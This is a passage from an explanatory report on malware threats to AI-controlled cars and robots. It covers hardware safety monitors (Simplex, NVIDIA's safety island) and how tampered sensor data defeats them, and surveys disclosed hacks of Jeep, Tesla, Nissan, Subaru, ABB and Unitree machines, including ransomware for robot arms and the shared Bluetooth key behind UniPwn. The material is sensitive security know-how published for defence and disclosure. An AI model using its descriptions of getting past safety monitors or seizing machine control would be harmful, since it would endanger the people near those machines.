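In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) monitored a program's running time, which is harder to fake. A computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving, while a separate chip timed every run of the control program. A normal run took between 4.6 and 5.7 microseconds. If a run took any longer or shorter, the chip took over, so it detected added code within 5.7 microseconds. Monitoring only the pendulum's movements took about 100 milliseconds to reveal an attack. But the timing check needs a program whose running time hardly varies, and Nesti and colleagues note that neural networks on graphics processors have highly variable delays. The check would therefore suit a motor controller much better than the computer that runs the learned model.

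### A safety island on a current chip

NVIDIA sells its Thor chip in one version for cars and another for robots. The chip combines a graphics processor for AI, 14 general-purpose cores and a "functional safety island", a group of processors with its own power supply, clock and connections. When NVIDIA launched its safety software for robots in June 2026, it announced that Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was building the chip into its system for detecting people.

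NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes the island on Orin, Thor's predecessor, in more detail. The island has four processors, each a lockstep pair with its own memory, and 3 MB of shared memory. Hardware firewalls block access from the rest of the chip. The island also has two CAN controllers. If a carmaker connects them to the brake network, the island can send a brake command while the AI computer is down.

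Another safety processor sits outside the chip. In the robot version, NVIDIA puts it on the carrier board, which is separate from the module that holds Thor. In the car version, it is an Infineon microcontroller, according to NVIDIA's *Error Reporting*. It watches a pin on Thor whose signal should keep switching on and off, and receives regular status messages from the island. NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps* states that the microcontroller starts a failover, a switch to a backup, when the island reports a critical error.

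NVIDIA rates the island as compatible with SIL 3, the second-highest of four levels in the main industrial safety standard. The rest of the chip reaches only SIL 2 for random hardware failures. These ratings measure how well the hardware copes with faults, not its resistance to an attacker.

The Orin island has no permanent memory, so the main chip's bootloader copies the island's program into it at every start. An attacker who can install a forged bootloader, perhaps by working out the maker's signing key, may therefore gain control of the island too. The island also exchanges data with the main processors through a shared part of the chip's main memory, according to NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*. Some link of this kind is unavoidable, but the island's software has to treat whatever it reads there as possibly forged.

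### When to overrule the AI

A safety processor needs a rule for when to step in. Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems. A complex controller does the normal work, and nobody has to prove that it is correct. A much simpler safety controller only keeps the machine out of danger. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent harm.

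"Too late" can have an exact meaning. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common method, in which engineers approximate the machine's motion as

ẋ = Ax + Bu

where x is a list of measurements such as position, speed and tilt, u is the command to the motors, and the matrices A and B describe how the machine responds. They then look for a matrix P such that the safety controller can bring the machine to rest from any state with xᵀPx ≤ 1 without breaking a physical limit on the way. These states form an ellipsoid. Well inside it, the complex controller can do whatever it likes, and when x comes close to the surface, the decision module switches.

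*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for self-driving cars. Its safety layer tests each action that the AI proposes. If the action fails, the layer tells the AI which limits the action broke and tests a second proposal. If that fails too, the layer uses its own safe action. The proof assumes that the test never approves an unsafe action, that the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and that each safe action leads to another such state. Every action the car takes is then either an approved proposal or the layer's own safe action. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at its proposals, so it also holds when malware makes them, as long as the malware can't change the test, the safe action or the measurements.

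Early Simplex systems couldn't meet that condition, because all three parts were programs on the same computer. Mohan and colleagues put the safety controller and the decision module on separate hardware, so that the pendulum would stay up even if an attacker had root access to the main computer. Simplex is still the usual proposal for machines with learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it to limit what such controllers may do, since realistic ones still can't be fully verified.

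Nesti and colleagues tested the idea on their rover. The safe side limited the speed to 1.5 m/s when the lidar detected a wall or an obstacle nearby, and to 1 m/s when it was closer. If it was closer still, the safe side stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The neural network normally commanded at most 1 m/s. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's output. The rover swerved more as it drove down the corridor, and the safe side slowed it several times near the walls, but it reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop. The attack was mild and used an input that the researchers had provided for it. It tested the speed limits but not whether malware could break out of the network's side of the chip.

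### The envelope monitor in numbers

The rover's speed limits are an example of an envelope monitor, a simple program that blocks commands outside fixed physical limits, whatever produced them. For a car, the most important limit is the distance to whatever is ahead. Suppose a car drives at v = 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, the monitor and brakes need t = 0.2 s to react, and the brakes slow the car by a = 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

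d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

The monitor compares d with the measured gap many times a second and brakes as soon as the gap is no longer larger than d, even if the AI's command is to accelerate. This check takes a few lines of code, which engineers can verify completely. The 0.2 seconds must include the wait for the next measurement, and the rover's lidar took one only every 0.1 seconds. The value of a must also suit the road. On a wet surface that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car would need 40.5 m to stop.

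Now suppose the range reading passes through the main computer, and malware there adds 10 m to it. The monitor still brakes when the reading falls to 21.75 m, but the true gap is then only 11.75 m. The car covers 3 m before the brakes act, which leaves 8.75 m for braking, so it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2·6·8.75) ≈ 11 m/s, or about 39 km/h, even though the monitor worked as designed. A larger safety margin doesn't solve the problem, because the malware can add 30 m instead of 10.

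False speed readings are just as harmful. If the monitor receives a reading of 10 m/s when the car is travelling at 15 m/s, it calculates a stopping distance of 10.3 m and brakes far too late. The monitor therefore needs its own range and wheel-speed sensors, connected so that the main computer can't alter their readings.

It also needs a way to find obstacles in the sensor data without relying on a learned model. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of Bansal and colleagues' design, uses a conventional lidar algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

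y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. For illustration, take k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 m. At the 21.75 m our car needs, the guarantee then covers only obstacles at least 0.54 m high. To cover a lower one, the car has to drive more slowly. The algorithm also doesn't recognise what an obstacle is, and the only response available to Perception Simplex is a full stop, so it sometimes brakes when the AI was doing nothing wrong.

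Designers want to use the AI's better information to avoid such stops. Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use lane positions from the learned model, which safety standards normally forbid. They argue, in part, that a fault in lane detection doesn't spread to obstacle detection because neither uses the other's results. That is reasonable for faults, but malware on the computer that runs both can falsify their results at the same time.

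NVIDIA goes further in a design for automated forklifts. Warehouse cameras and an AI program work out whether anyone is near the trailer that a forklift is loading. If nobody is, software on the safety island switches off some of the forklift's own safety functions so that the forklift can work faster. Another program switches them back on if a light fails or steam covers a lens. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, inspected the concept. But malware that can forge a message that nobody is there could probably use the island to turn protection off, and the program that checks for poor images wouldn't necessarily detect the forgery.

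### Conditions for isolation

A separate safety processor limits the damage from malware only under certain conditions:

- The main computer has no writable path to it. It can send requests, but it can't change the safety processor's memory, program or settings.
- Different people or keys control its updates. Otherwise an attacker who can update the main computer can also replace the monitor. The Triton malware, for example, reached the reprogrammable safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.
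- It has its own sensors for every quantity in its calculation.
- It has the final say over the motors and brakes. A monitor that asks the main computer to slow down is useless once malware controls that computer.

Updates are probably the hardest of these to get right today. Mohan and colleagues assumed that trusted engineers would update their system rarely and in person. A modern car or delivery robot gets its software over the air, often from one service that updates all its computers. A maker could leave the safety processor out of these updates, but would have to recall every machine to fix a bug in that processor.

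Even perfect isolation protects only against dangers that the designers thought of. Mohan and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged industrial motors. The motors normally ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz, and in one sequence Stuxnet drove them up to 1,410 Hz and then down to 2 Hz. A safety processor with no rule about motor frequency would not have stopped this. In the Binghamton experiment with the knife, a monitor that checked only the arm's speed would probably have detected nothing unusual. An altered delivery robot could take parcels to the wrong address, or film people through their windows, while staying within its speed limit.

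A safety processor that meets all the conditions can still turn many takeovers into stops.

### Machines that can't simply stop

The delivery robot can easily reach a safe state, a condition in which it causes no harm, by standing still on the pavement with its motors off. Most factory robot arms are also safe when stopped, and the traditional emergency stop just cuts their power. The safety processor in such machines needs very little software, and if it fails, a brake held open by electricity closes on its own.

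A car on a motorway cannot reach such a state immediately. At 30 m/s and a moderate deceleration of 4 m/s², it takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 m to stop, and someone or something has to steer throughout. Stopping in the lane may also cause a crash from behind. Engineers therefore speak of a minimal risk condition, such as standing at the roadside, which the car has to drive to. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) lists an amendment, proposed in May, that would specify fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and set a deceleration of 4 m/s². If the main computer is compromised, the safety processor has to find the lane and the surrounding traffic itself to pull over, which makes it more complex and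 harder to verify.

An aircraft can't stop until it has landed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground by taking over with a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. The system still needs working flight controls. Aircraft often have several flight computers so that the others can carry on when one fails, but if they all run the same software, the same malware may work on all of them.

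A humanoid robot needs power even to stand still, so it falls over when the power goes off. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. They set up a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone broke the beam, a certified safety controller sent a stop message by radio. Established methods can quantify the risk up to this point. In the Siemens reference design the researchers cite, the part that evaluates the signal fails dangerously about once in 200 million hours. But no comparable figure exists for the next step, in which software on the robot's ordinary Linux computer received the message and told the balancing program to stand still.

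Malware on that computer could ignore the message, and cutting the power from outside would make the robot fall, possibly onto the person who had broken the beam.

Researchers are now working on better ways to stop a humanoid. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates, during operation, the probability that the robot can reach a stable standing position within a time limit without falling or hitting anything. The robot stops as soon as the estimate drops below a chosen value, while a stop is still likely to succeed. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that also decides whether a controlled fall would be better than trying to stay upright. It successfully stopped a simulated G1 from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions and failed from about 6,500.

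Both systems rely on learned models to decide when and how to stop, whereas Simplex relies on a safety controller simple enough to verify. Both would also need to run on their own protected computer to be of much use against malware. The international standards body ISO is working on safety requirements for self-balancing industrial robots. These requirements were still a committee draft in June 2026, and the draft excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial places.

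## Experiments that attacked vehicles

Tesla began signing the firmware of its cars' control units in September 2016, just after Chinese researchers had shown the company they could take over a Model S by radio. Attacks like this, in which researchers break into a car and report the flaws to its maker, are the most detailed evidence of what malware can do to a vehicle's controls.

### From the diagnostic port to a phone call

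In 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego plugged a laptop into a car's diagnostic port and sent their own messages on its CAN bus. In the laboratory and in road tests, they stopped the engine, falsified the speedometer, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal. They also stored code in the car's ECUs and designed one attack that would erase its own traces after a crash.

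The same two groups spent the next year looking for ways to break into a car without a cable. Checkoway and colleagues worked on a mid-priced saloon with fewer than 30 ECUs. Its maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 cars of that model that year. Every route in this table gave them full control of the car. The last column gives their own estimate of the effort needed to develop each attack.

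| Way in | What the attacker needs | Would anyone notice? | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with false firmware | Someone to put it in the player | Yes, a cryptic message appears | Medium |
| Disc with a doctored song | Someone to play it | Yes, the disc seems faulty | Medium to high |
| Workshop diagnostic tool | Access to the garage's network | No | Low |
| Bluetooth, through a phone | Malware on a phone already paired with the car | No | Low to medium |
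| Bluetooth, directly | Hours within radio range | No | Low to medium |
| Phone call to the car's modem | A phone and a sound recording | No | Medium to high |

Attackers could reach the brakes by all these routes because of the car's wiring. The car had several CAN buses, but industry experts told the researchers that carmakers had often separated them for bandwidth and ease of integration rather than for security. A few ECUs were connected to two buses and passed messages between them, and anyone with access to one bus could rewrite the firmware of those ECUs, just as mechanics do.

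An attack could have spread furthest through the workshop tool, a paperback-sized computer that mechanics connect to cars. The researchers wrote a worm that spread from one tool to any other in range. An infected tool put malware into each car it was connected to, and the malware waited for a trigger such as a set date.

The direct Bluetooth attack was slower. The car answered pairing requests without any action by the driver, so a laptop could try eight or nine PINs a minute. Finding the right one takes about ten hours on average, and three trials took 13.5, 12.5 and 0.25 hours. The researchers also called the car's modem and played it a sound that carried the attack, using only an ordinary telephone and an iPod with earphones.

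Neither group named the car or published the details of its attacks. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek did publish the details of theirs, in which they used a cable to attack the steering and other systems of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. Toyota replied that it and the rest of the industry focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the car. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, such replies persuaded the pair to attempt a remote attack.

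### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they reached the controls of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its mobile-phone connection. The Jeep was one of the three cars that had looked most promising as targets in their earlier survey of vehicle designs. It had many radio links, a simple internal network and several features that let a computer steer or brake.

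The Jeep's entertainment computer was connected to both of the car's CAN buses and had two processors. The main processor ran the screen, Wi-Fi and mobile connection. A smaller chip sent and received CAN messages, and the main processor could request only a fixed set of them. The researchers got in through a service on the main processor that accepted network commands without a password. They still could not send a steering command, because the smaller chip had no function for relaying one.

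But the main processor could also install new firmware on the small chip, which did not check for a signature. Valasek and Miller spent several weeks working out how the chip's program functioned, then added code to forward any message they chose. The maker had designed the update to run from a USB stick, so Valasek and Miller also had to find a way to start it remotely. Replacing the firmware took about 25 seconds, including the restart.

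The attack worked from farther away than Miller and Valasek had expected. They first reached the service over the car's Wi-Fi, then through a small home base station for the Sprint mobile network. They had assumed that Sprint's ordinary towers would block traffic between devices, but the towers did not. Valasek connected from Pittsburgh to the Jeep in St. Louis.

#### What worked at which speed

An attacker who controlled only the entertainment computer could change the radio volume, air conditioning and screen, and track the car's position. Reprogramming the chip also let the attacker operate controls on the CAN buses. Ordinary messages could operate the indicators, door locks and rev counter, but stopping the engine or disabling the brakes required diagnostic messages, which are meant for mechanics. Most of the Jeep's ECUs ignored diagnostic messages above 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h).

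The Jeep's parking assistant steers with ordinary messages, which should have made steering easier to attack. But the real assistant kept sending its own messages, and when these conflicted with the false ones, the feature switched itself off. Automatic braking did the same when sent false collision warnings, whereas the Toyota had obeyed whichever message arrived more often. To steer, Valasek and Miller first had to silence the real parking assistant with a diagnostic message, which again limited them to low speed. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for software flaws, reported in *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) that at the time of the announcement they could turn the wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

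Press accounts have blurred these limits. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, writes that the pair had shown how to kill the engine on a highway. The CERT Coordination Center, drawing on the original Wired article, states that they disabled the transmission and that the driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it. It lists stopping the engine among the effects that worked only at lower speeds, which agrees with the researchers' own paper. Losing drive in motorway traffic is still dangerous, but the driver could steer and brake.

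#### How many cars were exposed

Valasek and Miller scanned Sprint's network for cars that answered in the same way. In one session they found 2,695, and 21 of these turned up twice. Biologists use a similar count of repeats to estimate how many fish are in a lake, since the fewer repeats there are, the larger the population must be. With M and C as the two sample sizes and R as the number of repeats, the formula they used is

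N ≈ (M − 1)(C − 1)/(R − 2) = 2,694 × 2,694/19 ≈ 382,000

The formula's estimate is uncertain by about 89,000 vehicles either way, so the researchers published a range of 292,000 to 471,000. They acknowledged that a network scan doesn't quite fit the formula's assumptions, and they did not break into any of the cars they found.

Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the two researchers concluded that their estimate had been too low. But the recall covered every model that might be affected, so some of those cars may never have been reachable over the mobile network. An infected car could search for others, so a worm could have spread through the reachable ones without their drivers doing anything.

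#### Repair

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, about the rewritable chip in March 2015 and about the mobile connection in May. The company released an update on 16 July, five days before Wired published the story. Owners had to install it themselves or visit a dealer. About a week after the update, Sprint began blocking the traffic on its network. This protected cars without the update, except from attackers close enough to use Wi-Fi or their own base station.

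### The same Jeep at higher speed, 2016

A year later Miller and Valasek removed most of the speed limits on their attacks, this time through a cable. Threatpost reported from their talk that they took one ECU offline, replaced its firmware, and sent false readings for speed and engine revolutions. The power steering took its speed reading from wiring that the attackers could write to, so it entered its diagnostic mode while the car was moving fast, which it should never do. They could turn the wheel sharply at any speed, and apply the parking brake and keep it on. In Fowler's account of their video, one turn left skid marks and another put the Jeep in a ditch.

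Fiat Chrysler pointed out that the talk showed no new way into the car by radio, and argued that the previous year's fixes would have stopped a remote version of the attack. The researchers disputed the claim about the fixes. Their argument has some merit, because in 2015 they could send any message remotely that they could send by cable. But nobody demonstrated the high-speed steering attack over a radio link, so it counts as an attack with physical access. Valasek called for carmakers to sign their firmware instead of relying on two-byte checksums.

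### Tesla before and after code signing

Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, announced its first Tesla attack a few weeks after that talk. In *Car Hacking Research* (2016), it reported remotely controlling an unmodified Model S while it was parked and while it was moving. Nie, Liu and Du (2017) later explained the attack in *Free-Fall*.

Many Teslas remembered the name of the guest Wi-Fi at Tesla's workshops and charging stations and joined it automatically. The researchers set up a false network with that name and directed the car's web browser to their own page. An attack over the mobile network would have required the driver to open such a page by mistake. The browser was years out of date, and the core of the operating system had a flaw that had been public since 2013. By exploiting both, the researchers gained root access to the computer behind the central screen.

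A gateway separated that computer from the CAN buses. Its maintenance login had a fixed password, and it accepted new firmware if the checksum was correct, so the researchers calculated the correct checksum for firmware they had modified.

The researchers could use the gateway to open the boot and sunroof and to move the seats and mirrors. They could also block messages to other ECUs. Some ECUs reject certain commands at high speed, but they get the speed reading from the gateway, so blocking it let the researchers open the boot on a fast-moving car. The most serious effect came from switching the stability-control unit into its programming mode at low speed. The speed display froze and the driver lost power assistance for steering and brakes, which still worked but took more effort.

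Tesla released an over-the-air fix ten days after receiving the report. Fiat Chrysler had taken about nine months from the first report to release one, and then relied on owners and dealers to install it. Tesla also added code signing, so the gateway checks the signature on an updater program, and the updater checks each ECU's firmware before installing it.

In 2017 Keen got past the new check. *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reported control of the CAN bus and ECUs on cars with the latest firmware, and *Over-the-Air* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explained how the attack worked. Two programs on the gateway handled file names differently, so an unsigned file could replace the updater without anyone breaking the signature algorithm. Although Tesla had signed its updates, the bootloader ran this file at the next start without the check that full secure boot would have made.

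The new defences still made the attack harder. Tesla had fixed almost all the publicly known flaws in the operating system's core, so the team had to find a new one, which they said took a lot of work. Tesla patched the 2017 flaws over the air that July and told Keen that most active cars had received the fix.

### Reaching the computer that drives

The attacks described so far took over entertainment computers, gateways and ECUs, but not the computer that interprets the camera images. In their 2017 work, Nie and colleagues also broke into that computer in a Tesla Model X. This Autopilot computer, which runs the driver-assistance software, had few connections to the outside world, but it had to receive updates from the entertainment side. Its update program ran with root access and accepted some commands without authorization. The researchers used these commands to obtain a password that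 gave them root access. They believed this was the first public break-in to an Autopilot module.

Two years later, Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described an attack on a Model S with software from 2018. Through a compromised Autopilot computer, the team steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on. They did not have to alter the learned model, because the steering normally accepts commands from that computer. Tesla answered that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main flaw behind the attack. The team also misled the lane recognition with stickers on the road, which requires no malware.

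This is more direct evidence than the Jeep experiment on whether malware can take over the AI in a car, but it is old. Tesla has since replaced both the hardware and the software, and later break-ins to its driving computer include fault injection, which requires physical access to the circuit board.

### Breaking into the screen is not driving the car

Pwn2Own Automotive, a yearly contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, pays researchers for working attacks on current products. In January 2026 they demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws in three days and earned $1,047,000, up from $886,000 the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *Infotainment, EV Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $1M at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026).

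The successful attack on a Tesla went through a USB port. The French team Synacktiv combined two flaws, one that leaked information from memory and one that let them write outside the permitted memory area. Help Net Security's *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive* (2026) reports that this gave them root access to the entertainment system. The prize was $35,000. heise online's *Pwn2Own Automotive Competition* (2026) called the event a debacle for carmakers like Tesla. None of these reports mentions control of the steering, brakes or motor. In Keen's attacks, root access to the entertainment system was an early step, and the attackers still had to get through the gateway.

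Many of the other targets were not in cars. The largest single prize, $60,000, went to an attack on an Alpitronic fast charger through its charging plug. Another team got the game Doom running on a charger's screen. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues had warned that a compromised charger could be used to attack every car that plugs into it. The contest entries show that an attacker can carry out the first step, taking over a charger.

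Of the remote attacks demonstrated in 2025, the one most like the Jeep attack was on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. Researchers from the Hungarian security company PCAutomotive presented it in April at the Black Hat Asia conference. They entered the entertainment system over Bluetooth, then kept their access over the mobile network so that they no longer had to be near the car. They could track it, record conversations, and operate the doors, wipers, horn and mirrors. They could also turn the steering wheel, even while the car was moving. A decade after the Jeep attack, it was therefore still possible to reach the steering of at least one mass-market car through its entertainment system.

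In July 2025 the same company, by then called PCA Cyber Security, published PerfektBlue, a group of Bluetooth flaws in a software package from the supplier OpenSynergy. The researchers used them to run their own code on entertainment systems from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda. The attacker had to be within a few metres, and in many cases the driver had to accept a pairing request. Volkswagen said that steering and brakes were not affected. OpenSynergy had supplied fixes in September 2024, but because these had to pass through other suppliers and the carmakers, at least one manufacturer had not received them by the following summer.

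Attacks through a carmaker's website need no malware in the car. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described getting into a Subaru employee portal by resetting an employee's password. Through the portal they could lock and unlock the doors, start the engine and see a year of past locations for cars connected to Subaru's service in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report. Code signing on the car could not have blocked these commands, because they came from Subaru's own servers and the car treated them as genuine. But the portal could not steer the car, because it offered only the functions Subaru had built into it.

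### From one car to the fleet

Miller and Valasek attacked the Jeep because it looked like an easy target, so their success is weak evidence of how vulnerable the average car was in 2014. Their findings are more likely to apply to related models, because carmakers build many models on a few shared platforms. The scan of Sprint's network found the same exposed service in Dodge, Ram and Chrysler vehicles from three model years.

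The effort behind a staged attack can also be a poor guide to how hard it would be to repeat, because most of it goes into the first car. A US government notice, IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, puts the Jeep study at several months of work, and Miller and Valasek, who carried it out, described it as the result of three years in the field. Checkoway and colleagues had to buy several spare units because failed attempts left some unusable. Miller and Valasek agreed with Fiat Chrysler that an attack like theirs took a lot of time and effort, and said the average person need not worry about it. But once they had finished the modified firmware, the next Jeep would have taken them a minute or so, and someone who obtained their tools would have needed much less skill.

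None of these experiments shows how often criminals attack cars. The number of flaws found at a contest depends on the prizes and on who enters. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026) notes that Synacktiv was the only team to try the Tesla USB target, so the success rate for that target was one out of one. The Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026) reports that one team couldn't get its attack on a Kenwood system to work in the time allowed, although it might have succeeded with another week.

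Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that it knew of no real case of anyone unlawfully hacking one of its vehicles remotely. This is some evidence that such attacks were rare, but the company could have missed an attack that left no traces. Koscher's group had already designed an attack in 2010 that would remove its own traces.

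## Experiments that attacked robots

In the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that costs about $20,000, the computer that answers Bluetooth requests also runs the software that makes the robot walk. In a car, by contrast, an attacker who takes over the entertainment computer usually has to get past a gateway to reach the brakes. Researchers got root access to the G1's computer by radio in 2025 and again, through different flaws, in 2026, without having to fool a learned model either time.

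### Factory arms that accepted any firmware

Early experiments targeted the robot arms that weld and assemble products in factories. Each arm has a controller, a computer that turns an instruction such as "move axis 1 by 30 degrees" into signals for the motors. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues reported taking over the controller of an ABB arm through a network. The controller accepted unsigned firmware, so an intruder could make changes to its software that remained after a restart.

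The researchers started from the requirements that a robot read its sensors accurately, follow its program, move precisely and not hurt anyone. They described five kinds of attack that violate these requirements. An attacker can change how the controller drives the motors, change the arm's calibration, or edit the program it runs. The other two attacks concern the robot's status. In one, the operator's screen might show that the motors are off when they are on.

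In the laboratory, the team changed the configuration of an ABB IRB 140 so that the robot drew a line 2 mm out of place, according to the trade magazine Drives & Controls. An error of that size can make a product fail. A safety processor that checked only the arm's speed and reach would not have detected the error.

Preparing such an attack was fairly cheap. Some makers let anyone download their controller firmware. ABB's simulator shared most of its code, and therefore most of its flaws, with the real controller. A used IRB 140 robot with an outdated controller cost between $13,000 and $28,950.

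Quarta and colleagues also spent about two weeks searching two public indexes of internet-connected devices for robots that strangers could reach. They found 28 robots with a file server open to the internet. One ABB controller let anyone log in. The 28 robots are a tiny fraction of the about 1.3 million that factories were expected to have by 2018, but the search covered only one type of service and a few large makers. The search also found 1,044 industrial routers of a single brand, a type that robot makers supply for remote maintenance.

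The team sent a questionnaire to 50 specialists and got 20 answers. About 30% had robots accessible from the internet, and more than half did not consider a cyberattack realistic. Twenty answers are too few to say much about factories in general. *Rogue Robots*, a white paper by the same team, reports that ABB welcomed the team's suggestions and began planning changes to its current products.

### Ransomware for a robot arm

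Ransomware is malware that locks a device or encrypts its files until the owner pays. *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) describes ransomware written for the UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots that can work next to people without a cage. Another team had already written ransomware for Nao, a small social robot, but a factory has more reason to pay. Quarta and colleagues quote a manager at the robot maker FANUC who put the profit lost to unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute.

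The ransomware, called Akerbeltz, gained root access through a USB port on the arm's handheld control panel or over the local network. It then changed the login, closed the ports that other computers used to control the arm, disabled the default safety configuration and encrypted the factory's own programs. A ransom message covered the screen of the control panel. The researchers filmed the USB version but did not release the code.

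A factory that paid and got its programs back would still have to repeat the risk assessment and safety approval before putting the arm back to work, because under the maker's safety instructions a robot with any changed safety parameter counts as a new machine.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found the controller's start-up firmware and its safety controller easy to reach. They argued that malware there could probably damage the robot beyond repair, but they did not test this. They worked for Alias Robotics, a robot security company that was developing a protective product for these arms, so their broader claims, such as having found more than 300 new flaws, call for some caution. The video of the locked arm is better evidence. When they confronted Universal Robots' representatives, the representatives replied that the robot "is designed to be open".

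Universal Robots had another serious flaw in 2026, CVE-2026-8153, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A flaw typically gets this score when an attacker can exploit it over a network to gain full control, without a login or any action by a user. The score doesn't measure how hard it is to get into a position to send messages to the robot. In a well-run factory, the robots have their own network behind a firewall, so an outsider would first have to take over a computer on that network or find a maintenance connection left open.

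### One key for all of Unitree's robots

Much of the recent research concerns Unitree's robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is mainly because they are available and affordable. The long list of Unitree flaws is therefore weak evidence that other makers' robots are better protected.

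Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the attack known as UniPwn on 20 September 2025. It exploits the Wi-Fi setup process, in which the owner sends the network's name and password to a new robot over Bluetooth. The robot expected these messages to be encrypted, but every unit used the same key. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs share this key. Makris had already posted it online in July.

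The robot required proof that the sender was an authorised user, but the proof was a single fixed word, encrypted with that same key. It then inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a command that it ran with root access. It did not check whether they contained anything else, so an attacker could hide a command in either one.

The published attack tool could restart the robot, switch on remote login or run any other command the attacker chose. *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) notes that a restart can take 10 to 15 seconds. This is a nuisance if a robot dog is lying on the floor, but a standing humanoid would probably fall because it needs its balancing software. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also hide malware in the start-up routine, send the robot's data elsewhere and block new firmware without the owner's knowledge.

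Root access also covered the software that controls the robot's movement. On the G1's main computer, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found one program supervising 26 others, including those for walking, estimating posture and recognising speech. They did not report using the Bluetooth flaw to steer a robot, but they installed an AI agent on the G1 that mapped the maker's cloud service from inside and prepared attacks on it. For ethical reasons, the team withheld the logins that might have worked.

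Their paper calls the G1's security the most mature the team had seen in a commercial robot. It also says the G1 has no secrets built into its software, which is hard to reconcile with the shared keys it describes. The team recorded the robot sending reports on its battery, joints and programs to Unitree's servers every five minutes. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) says the data included sound and pictures, but the shorter paper says the team could not confirm this. Either way, the reports came from Unitree's own software, not from malware.

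One flaw could affect both Unitree's robot dogs and its humanoids because they share a software base. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, traces all of the company's models to the same original code. Jeep, Dodge and Ram vehicles shared a flaw in the same way ten years earlier.

Makris found the flaw in April 2025, and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May. According to their timeline, the company set up a security address but refused their offer to demonstrate the attack in person. In July it wrote that fixes would require a redesign "taking quarters or years", and then stopped replying. Nine days after Makris and Finisterre published their attack, Unitree announced it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

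### Updates that anyone could write

Makris also discovered the problem with Unitree's firmware updates, CVE-2026-1442, which became public in February 2026. Each update file contained the encrypted software, a number called a seed, and a checksum. The robot calculated the decryption key from the seed and constants stored in its update program. Each of the two generations of robots used one set of constants, so an attacker who extracted a set once could forge updates for that whole generation. The attacker could also calculate a valid checksum, because doing so requires no secret.

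AHA! published the flaw without first warning Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. A tool for unpacking and rebuilding the updates came out the same day.

Someone who already had root access through UniPwn could use a forged update to keep it, though the flaw does not itself get an attacker into the robot. AHA! warned that a second flaw giving control over the update process would let an attacker update robots in the field at any time.

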